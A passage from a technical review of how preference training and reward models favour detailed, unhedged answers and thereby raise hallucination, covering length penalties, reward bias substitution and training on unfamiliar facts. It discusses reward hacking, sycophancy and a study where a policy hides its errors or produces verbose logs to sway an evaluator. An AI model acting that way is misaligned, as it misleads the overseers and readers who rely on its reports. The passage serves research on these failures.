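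A reward model's bias toward a style matters most when the better answer is the plainer one. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on RM-Bench-Hard, which pairs a correct answer in a plain style with an incorrect one in a more elaborate style. The models chose the correct answer 52.5% of the time on average, and the best model did so 60% of the time. On a second set, built from Chatbot Arena votes so that style and human preference conflict, the models agreed with the voters between 20% and 51% of the time. Both sets consist of deliberately difficult comparisons, so these figures do not measure how often reward models go wrong in general, but they do show that style can cancel out what a reward model has learned about correctness.

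### Penalties for expressed uncertainty

A model that is unsure of a detail can leave it out, state it as fact or hedge it with a phrase such as "I think". The hedge would help readers. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the model's confidence, people became better at estimating its accuracy. But a reward model may give the hedged answer a lower score.

Fein and colleagues measured this on four sets of questions by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They argue that a good reward model should score correct answers above wrong ones, and that the hedge should lower the score of a correct answer but raise the score of a wrong one, where the warning is appropriate. In most of their tests, the reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged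 wrong answer above the plain wrong one only 2.4% of the time.

The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer carried a warning. The last column of the table shows the drop for each model. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one in more than half of cases.

Such a penalty might be reasonable if it fell mainly on needless warnings. Fein and colleagues tested this by separating the questions a reward model could answer from those it could not. A question counted as answerable if the model ranked the correct answer first when nothing was hedged. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B penalized hedging almost as often when it had no basis for confidence. It preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could answer the question and 98.6% when it could not.

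The researchers then identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones and subtracted it before the model computed its score. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer almost disappeared in the four newer models, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the plain version higher on 65% of the MMLU questions it could answer and on only 34% of those it could not. The reward model therefore contained some information about when a warning was appropriate, but its general penalty for hedging had outweighed it.

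Correcting for length alone would not remove this pressure and could add to it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter but more overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions.

The penalty favors stating uncertain details as fact. Suppose B's writer is only 60% sure of the year in which the scientist moved to Paris. If the writer states the year without a hedge, the answer gets credit for a specific fact, and the rater will probably not check it. Adding "I think" would warn the reader but lower the score.

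### How much of the preference is justified

A fair objection is that people prefer detailed answers because detail is useful. Someone who asks about a scientist's life usually wants more than nine facts. B supplies 19 true claims that A lacks, and a rater who chose B for those claims would not be mistaken.

Detail can also be a sign of knowledge, because a person who knows a subject well can say more about it, and making up a long, consistent account takes some effort. Even in model output, style can indicate accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' second experiment, answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors according to the researchers' labels, but the crowdworkers did not notice this. However, a language model can write an invented detail as easily as a true one, so the amount of detail is weaker evidence of knowledge than it would be from a human expert.

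A simple calculation separates the useful part of the added detail from the part that earns credit only because nobody checked it. As before, a true claim is worth one unit to the reader and a false one costs $c$ units. Suppose the rater gives one point for every claim that seems true, takes off $c$ points for every error noticed, and notices a fraction $d$ of the false claims. If an added claim is true with probability $q$, then on average

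$$\text{value to the reader} = 1 - (1+c)(1-q)$$

$$\text{credit from the rater} = 1 - d\,(1+c)(1-q)$$

The two are equal if the rater notices every error ($d = 1$) or if there are no errors ($q = 1$). Otherwise the rater gives too much credit, by $(1-d)(1+c)(1-q)$ per claim.

B adds 30 claims to those in A, and 11 of the 30 are false. The table shows the value of the added claims and the score they would get from a rater who notices one error in five.

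| | If an error costs 1 unit | If an error costs 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the additions to the reader | +8.0 | −14.0 |
| Credit from the rater | +25.6 | +21.2 |
| Excess credit | 17.6 | 35.2 |

If an error subtracts one unit, the rater is right to prefer B, but does so by too wide a margin. If an error subtracts three units, the additions leave the reader worse off, yet the rater still prefers B by a wide margin. The rater would have to notice about 68% of the false additions to prefer A.

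Under the formula, a claim that is certain to be false still earns positive credit when $d$ is below $1/(1+c)$, or one in four if the penalty for an error is three units. Inventing a detail then raises the expected score even when the writer knows it is wrong.

Real raters are less mechanical than this. They probably give less credit for the fortieth fact than for the fourth, and a single obvious blunder can make them distrust the whole answer. They may also notice far more errors in subjects they know. All of this would reduce the advantage of invented detail, but the excess credit would disappear only if raters caught every error or allowed for those they had missed. With an accurate estimate of how many errors they miss, raters could correct the average score, but they still would not know which of B's claims to distrust.

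## How optimisation makes answers more detailed than the reference model's

Raters and reward models rate answer B higher for details that nobody has checked. Even if they rate it only slightly higher, training can make the model write detailed answers almost every time. How often it does so depends on how often the reference model already writes such answers, how much more reward they earn, and how strong the KL penalty is.

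### The best policy for a given reward

The training objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. One policy maximises it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, one can use this formula to rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

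$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the objective for every other policy, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

For two answers to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\; e^{\,(r(B)-r(A))/\beta}$$

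Suppose the reference model writes the detailed answer B 20% of the time and A otherwise, and B's reward is higher by 1. The odds of B start at one to four. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies them by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the policy writes B 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the policy writes B 97% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that raters choose B about 73% of the time. They choose A the other 27% or so, but the policy with $\beta = 0.2$ produces A only 3% of the time, because the objective rewards a high average score and not a match to the spread of raters' opinions. The value of $\beta$ also means little without the scale of the rewards because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it.

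Real training only approximates this solution because the network has limited capacity and training stops after a limited number of steps. DPO aims for the same solution, using a reward inferred from the preference pairs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to work out what happens to any measurable trait $g$ of an answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

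They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but $g$ could equally be the number of claims in an answer. Training raises that number exactly when the reference model's answers with more claims tend to have a higher exponentiated reward. The same holds if $g$ is the number of false claims. Fuller answers usually contain more errors as well as more facts, so rewarding fullness can raise the number of errors without favouring errors themselves.

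Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several answers from an SFT model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the experiment did not measure detail.

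### False details that the reference model finds plausible

The KL penalty discourages departures from the reference model, so it does little to prevent errors that the reference model already makes. Suppose the extra detail in B is the year in which the scientist moved to Paris, and the reference model gets the year right in 60% of the answers that include one. Then 12% of all its answers include the right year and 8% include a wrong one. If the reward model cannot distinguish right years from wrong ones, it gives both kinds of answer the extra point.

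| | No year | Right year | Wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Policy, β = 0.5 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Policy, β = 0.2 | 3% | 58% | 39% |

With $\beta = 0.2$, wrong years become almost five times as common because the policy gives a year nearly every time, whereas the reference model usually leaves it out. The policy is no worse at recalling the year, since 60% of the years it gives are still right.

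The penalty does keep a claim rare if the reference model almost never makes it. If the reference model wrote one time in a million that the scientist had moved to the Moon, the policy with $\beta = 0.2$ would write it about five times in a million, even if the claim earned the full extra point of reward. A larger $\beta$ would reduce the number of wrong years, but only by making answers without a year more common, so the number of right years would fall in the same proportion.

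### When one more claim pays

A policy does not usually choose between two finished answers. It can add a claim or leave it out, and the reward decides which habit training strengthens. The formula for the rater's credit shows when adding it pays. As before, the judge catches a fraction $d$ of false claims and deducts $c$ points for each. A claim that the judge does not catch now earns $v$ points instead of one. If the claim is true with probability $p$, the expected change in the score is

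$$v - d(v+c)(1-p)$$

This is positive, and the claim pays, when

$$p > 1 - \frac{v}{d\,(v+c)}$$

The table uses $v = 1$ and $c = 3$. Its last column applies the formula to the move to Paris, for which the writer is 60% sure of the year.

| Share of false claims caught (d) | A claim pays if it is more likely to be true than | Expected score for a claim that is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
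| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +0.6 |

If an undetected error harms the reader as much as a detected one, including the year is worth −0.6 to the reader in every row. A judge who catches half the errors still rewards including it.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A reward model scores the whole answer at once instead of adding up points for each claim, and a policy can follow the threshold only as well as it can distinguish claims that are likely to be true from those that are not.

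Kalai and colleagues derived similar thresholds in their 2025 paper for tests in which each question has a right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit only for correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". A model that is unsure therefore gets the best expected score by guessing. They propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than $t$ confident. For $t = 0.75$, this formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper lists it as 2. This scoring rule corresponds to the first row of the table, where the judge catches every error.

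Benchmarks without penalties have a threshold of zero because errors lose no points. In the last row of the table, the threshold is zero despite a penalty of 3 points, because the judge misses most errors. Telling the model about the penalty would not help. To bring the threshold back to 0.75, the judge would have to either catch every error or deduct 15 points for each one it caught. A penalty that large would do a lot of damage whenever the judge mistook a true claim for a false one.

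The argument about benchmarks does not apply directly to long answers. If a biography is marked wrong for a single falsehood, every additional claim risks losing all the credit, so a short answer is safest. Detail raises the score when claims earn credit separately or when the judge scores the overall impression. Kalai and colleagues say it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination in biographies.

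Scoring also affects models by influencing which methods developers adopt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four leading models of the time answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This method reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

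Preference training does reduce some falsehoods. The 2025 paper cites evidence that RLHF and DPO make models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is consistent with the formula, since raters probably recognise a well-known myth far more often than a wrong year in an obscure biography, and a higher $d$ raises the threshold.

Suspicious evaluators can also reward detail. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple cases in which an agent does tasks on a computer and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. In some cases, the best-rewarded policy hides its errors, so the evaluator overestimates it. In others, the evaluator doubts that a silent log means success, so the agent learns to produce verbose logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Some of a chatbot's extra detail could likewise help convince the rater that it has done the work,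 though the analysis is theoretical and does not cover factual answers.

### Early experiments on length

The first detailed experiments measured length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD consists of conversations with automatically generated preferences. Standard PPO made the answers longer on all three and more than doubled their length on WebGPT.

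The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. It gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length, which was longer than the SFT model's average. An LLM judge compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens: SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
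| PPO with a length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate against SFT: standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone produced nearly the same win rates as using a reward model trained on preferences. The judge's bias towards long answers cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than training on length did, but won less often. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also lowered the win rate on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with descriptive text. If so, rewarding length under a KL penalty would encourage plausible detail, although the researchers did not check whether the added descriptions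 were true.

When they compared PPO and SFT answers of similar length, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty shortened the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, still longer than the SFT model's, and lowered the reward.

Training did not always lengthen answers, however. When the researchers balanced the Stack preferences so that chosen answers were, on average, no longer than rejected ones, the trained model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model (148 tokens) and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. Balancing worked less well on the other two datasets. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length.

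DPO also made answers longer, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries. The chosen answers in the training data were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones for dialogues and 8% longer for summaries, but the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ made them even longer, as expected from the solution for $\pi^*$.

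These models are old and small, and reward models have changed since. Several recent reward models penalise padding, as the tests on mathematics solutions showed, but answers still grow longer in some newer experiments. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the tendency persists across training methods and that faulty reward models alone cannot explain it.

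### Length penalties

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for every token, replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda \ell$, where $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. The best policy then has the same form as before, with the reduced reward in the exponent. Park and colleagues derived the corresponding change to DPO, which attributes part of each preference for a longer answer to length and trains the policy less on that preference. Their models' answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's. They also won more often than answers from ordinary DPO models kept equally short with a large $\beta$, by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. A length penalty is therefore a better way to control length than a heavier KL penalty, which also limits useful changes.

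Like the length deductions used in evaluations, though, a length penalty does not target falsehood. Suppose the words of a claim cost $k$ points. The expected change in the score from adding it becomes

$$v - k - d(v+c)(1-p)$$

With $v = 1$, $c = 3$, $d = 0.25$ and $k = 0.5$, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.5, so the penalty can remove some doubtful claims. But a certainly true claim still scores only 1 point more than a certainly false one, compared with 4 points more if the judge caught every error. If the judge catches no errors, the gap disappears and the penalty removes whichever claims add the least to the score for their length, so it could remove a dull but important fact and keep a vivid invention.

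*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of a reward model narrowly favouring a long false answer over a short correct one. The question is why leaves change colour, and the false answer is well formatted but attributes the colour to an invented "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored it 0.016 higher than the correct answer, which under the Bradley–Terry model gives it a barely above 50% chance of being preferred. A length penalty could reverse such a close result, but it would do the same to a long correct answer that narrowly beat a short wrong one.

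The same researchers tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character on FsfairX. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% when the better answer was shorter, and fell from 95.1% to 93.5% when it was longer. They also used a second reward model, GRM, to label training pairs for a Llama model. With the penalty, the trained model's answers were 28% shorter and its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its raw win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Neither win rate measures the answers' factual accuracy.

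A penalty that one subtracts also creates a shortcut, because an answer can gain points by being short even if it is useless. In Li and colleagues' experiments, policies trained this way rapidly cut their length and got worse at the task, whatever the size of the penalty. They propose multiplying the reward instead:

$$\hat r = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, halving an answer of average length raises its scaled reward from 0.45 to 0.60 if the original reward is 0.9, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 if the original reward is 0.1, so an answer gains little from being short unless it is already good. With this method, Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test of helpfulness, rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its answers averaged 1,178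 tokens, almost exactly their original length. But an answer still counts as good if the reward model scores it highly, so a convincing false answer counts as good too.

Researchers can also correct the reward model. Fein and colleagues removed the internal activity associated with length, using the method they had applied to hedging. AllenAI-Llama-8B then chose verbose correct solutions 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and did no worse on concise ones. The older DeBERTa model had seemed accurate because it preferred longer solutions, and its accuracy on verbose correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%.

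### Pressure that moves to another feature

When one bias is corrected, the policy can still exploit others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their experiment, for example, a length penalty made a model overconfident. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model, with four runs each for no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong one.

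| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, where the model only has to choose among given options, did not change. Without the length penalty, RLHF left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. A likely reason is that the model cut hedges, which take up words and which many reward models score down. That cannot explain all of the damage, because removing "I think" does not make a correct answer wrong. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model. TriviaQA asks for short answers, so the result does not show how a length penalty affects the claims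 in a biography.

The usual tests of reward models can miss such a shift because they use a fixed set of answers, while training leads the policy to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that estimates the effect of length on reward from a large pool of answers and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average correlation between length and reward in the pool from 0.32 to 0.04. On one benchmark, however, the four newer models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. A policy in training chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the correlation among those answers is the one that affects it.

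They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can determine how training with a corrected reward model will turn out. In their construction, the corrected reward model gives identical test results in four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The cases differ only in the reference model, yet training produces a clean success in one and a harmful substitution in another.

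Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward model to train policies or select answers from at least two different reference models. Researchers should then report how correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy have changed. None of the 30 published correction studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. For long factual answers, researchers also need to count supported and unsupported claims, because only these counts can show whether a policy under a length penalty has dropped invented claims or facts.

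## Why the added facts are less reliable than the first ones

In most experiments, the claims a model adds to make an answer fuller are less accurate than the ones it would have made anyway. This is partly because a model can reliably recall only a limited number of facts about a subject. Training can make this worse by teaching the model to write in more detail than its knowledge supports. If a model's fortieth claim were as likely to be true as its first, rewarding detail would do little harm. Answer B would then contain 36 true claims out of 40 and be just as reliable as answer A.

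### The precision of the added claims

The precision of the added claims is the share of supported claims among those that the trained model's answer has and the reference model's answer lacks. If B repeats everything in A, the totals are enough to calculate it, and the result is well below A's 90%:

$$P_{\text{added}} = \frac{S_B - S_A}{T_B - T_A} = \frac{28 - 9}{40 - 10} = \frac{19}{30} \approx 63\%$$

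Real answers rarely repeat each other so neatly. Suppose B left out three of A's true claims and made 33 new ones, 22 of them true. B would still have 28 true claims out of 40, but the precision of its new claims would be 67%. To calculate that precision exactly, a researcher has to match the claims in the two answers one by one. Published averages usually allow only the subtraction, which gives a net figure that can be negative if the longer answer contains fewer supported claims than the shorter one.

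Even a careful writer's precision normally falls somewhat as an answer gets longer. If a model makes nine claims, each 95% likely to be true, and adds a tenth that is 80% likely, its expected precision drops to 93.5%. The tenth claim may still be worth including. Lower precision in longer answers therefore does not by itself mean that the model has started inventing things.

### Experiments on length

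Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and checked the claims with BAFE, their own fact-checking tool. In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

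These figures imply a precision of roughly 90% both for the claims added between 100 and 200 words and for those added between 200 and 500. The estimates assume that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and that the longer biographies keep the content of the shorter ones. If these estimates are right, errors were about twice as common among the added claims as in the first 100 words, but did not become steadily more common after that.

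Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. An early error might lead to later ones, a long preceding text might make the model less accurate, or the model might run out of reliable facts and add doubtful ones.

To test whether errors lead to further errors, the researchers marked each claim as supported or unsupported and calculated how well each mark predicted later ones. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. They then falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2%, against 90.8% after the original sentence). This was a mild test because little else in a biography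 depends on the exact date of birth, and a wrong profession would probably cause more errors.

To test the effect of a long preceding text, researchers asked for a section on a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on the person's career, and checked only the career section. The precision of the career section stayed at about 92.5% even when the first section ran to more than 400 words.

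To test the third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words divided equally between two parts. They pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. For early life and personal life, precision was 82.5% when each answer kept to one topic and 85.4% when each covered both. Across all pairs of topics, the gap ranged from 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. The researchers concluded that exhaustion is the main cause of the decline.

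Exhaustion fits these results best, but the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody can list the facts GPT-4o has learned about a person. Minor details of a childhood are also harder to verify than those of a career, so some of the unsupported claims may be true. One of the study's examples also fits the explanation poorly. The 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru says that he became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh in 2009, which the researchers count as an error. The 100-word version gives February 2010, so the error apparently came from inconsistent recall rather than a lack of remaining facts.

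The study's main experiments used one model, and the drop of four points is modest. Zhao and colleagues also controlled length with an instruction, whereas preference training changes the model itself. An instruction to write 400 words about someone's childhood makes the model continue when it might otherwise have stopped. A reward for detail could do the same, but the experiment did not measure how strong that effect would be.

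### Steeper declines, and none

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found a much steeper decline. They tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics from Wikipedia. For each topic, a model answered five factual questions separately and then all five in a single response. In the combined responses, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Exhaustion cannot explain this decline, because the questions determined which facts the model had to give. Later questions may have been harder, but almost all the models did better when they answered the questions separately, so combining them also lowered accuracy.

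The same study found that errors come in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the next one was right only 24% of the time, compared with 45% otherwise. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that errors compound, which conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' result. But the runs do not prove that one error causes another. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. A run of errors suggests that the topic is obscure, and on an obscure topic the next answer is likely to be wrong whatever came before it.

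Some studies found no decline. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2024 on models that describe images, in which longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), language models rewrote doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. Short replies expanded the most, ending up with 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts on average. Most of the models were also 12 to 23 percentage points less precise on short replies than on long ones. Mistral's precision, for example, was 65% on short replies and 88% on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stayed between 90% and 95% whatever the length of the original, which shows that some models can add material without becoming less precise. These tasks are easier than writing a biography from memory, because a model with an image or a text to work from needs to recall fewer facts.

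*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often detects them about as well as more elaborate methods. This correlation does not show that length causes errors, because models may write more when a question is hard.

### Training on facts the model does not know

In these experiments, the same models wrote both the short and the long answers. Training can further lower the precision of the added claims if the example answers contain facts the model cannot recall.

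Lin and colleagues found this problem in a pilot study for FLAME that used only biographies and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They wanted training examples that were more accurate than the model's own writing, so they let the pretrained model look up relevant passages before it wrote. These retrieval-assisted biographies were more accurate. They then trained the model on them, first with SFT and then with DPO, always using the retrieval-assisted biography as the chosen answer and the model's unaided one as the rejected answer. They tested all the models on biographies of 183 other people.

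| | FActScore | Correct facts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO between the model's own biographies, favouring accurate ones | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO towards retrieval-assisted biographies | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

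DPO towards the more accurate biographies produced the least accurate model in the table. It made about ten more claims per biography than the model after SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies, but gave slightly fewer correct facts. The test biographies written with retrieval contained slightly fewer claims than the pretrained model's own (34.5 against 36.4), which suggests that the DPO model was not copying a fuller format.

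Lin and colleagues think the chosen biographies probably contained information unknown to the model, so training encouraged it to write about things it did not know. They did not isolate this cause: all the chosen answers came from one system and all the rejected answers from another, so DPO could have reinforced any difference between the two. The effect of SFT was also much smaller, at 2.2 points between the two sources of training text.

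Gekhman, Yona and colleagues isolated the effect of unknown facts more carefully in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short questions, which let them estimate what a model knew. For each question, they collected 170 answers from Google's PaLM 2-S and counted the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

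The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance on held-out questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and did worse on the test questions. A simple equation described test accuracy well, in percentage points:

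$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If the model learns unknown examples amounting to another tenth of the training set, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 points.

In the extreme case, the researchers trained the model for 50 passes on unknown facts alone. Its accuracy on facts that the pretrained model had consistently got right was only 56%, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded something. Removing the unknown facts from the training data largely prevented the decline. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns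 new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the names in them even in unrelated contexts, which may explain the decline.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and only short answers, and they left DPO to future work. Their results make Lin and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but don't confirm it for long biographies.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues propose a more general account in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). A model may be unable to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question in its training data, but it can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. When it is later asked another unfamiliar question, it produces an answer that fits that pattern.

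The researchers tested this idea with Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, the training answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to say this more often when a question was less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model did not learn to say it more often for less familiar questions.

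A model can learn from the biographies it is trained on how much detail to include. If those of little-known people give schools, dates and job titles, the model learns to include them. When asked about another little-known person, it supplies these details whether or not it has the facts.

The effect of unfamiliar facts on hallucination depends on where the training answers come from. In SFT, they often come from people or a stronger model, so they may contain facts the trained model hasn't learned. In PPO and GRPO, the policy generates the answers, so they add no outside facts. The SFT model in FLAME's larger experiment also generated its own DPO pairs, so unfamiliar facts in the chosen answers cannot explain the errors that DPO added.

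### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

Even when the policy writes the training answers, unfamiliar facts can do harm through the reward model. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and found that these models also fall back on a pattern. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, and if they were all incorrect, it learned to rate them as incorrect.

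The researchers then compared two reward models for biographies and for summaries of film and book plots. Both learned from answers that earned 2 points for each correct fact and lost 3 for each false one, according to FActScore. The standard reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, learned from GPT-3.5's answers. These included correct facts that the reward model could not identify as correct, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The conservative reward model learned from Llama 2 7B's answers, which contained many errors on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

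| Share of facts that are true | SFT | RL with the standard reward model | RL with the conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The policy trained with the conservative reward model gave about as many true facts as the policy trained with the other reward model, but far fewer false ones. When asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described the series only as short films featuring puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

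These reward models scored only factual accuracy. An ordinary reward model learns from general preferences, so its training does even less to reward detecting false details. The experiment therefore shows how a reward model can score unfamiliar claims incorrectly, but not how large the effect is in ordinary preference training.

A judge that overrates unfamiliar claims misses more of the false ones, so training rewards doubtful claims most often on obscure subjects, where the policy most needs correcting.

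### Whether more detail must bring more errors

Two groups of mathematical results that are often taken to mean a language model has to hallucinate depend on assumptions that a chat assistant need not meet.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a theorem about a pretrained model that writes without a prompt. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that each training text contains no errors and at most one such fact, that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means that the statements it produces with a given probability occur in real text with about the same probability.

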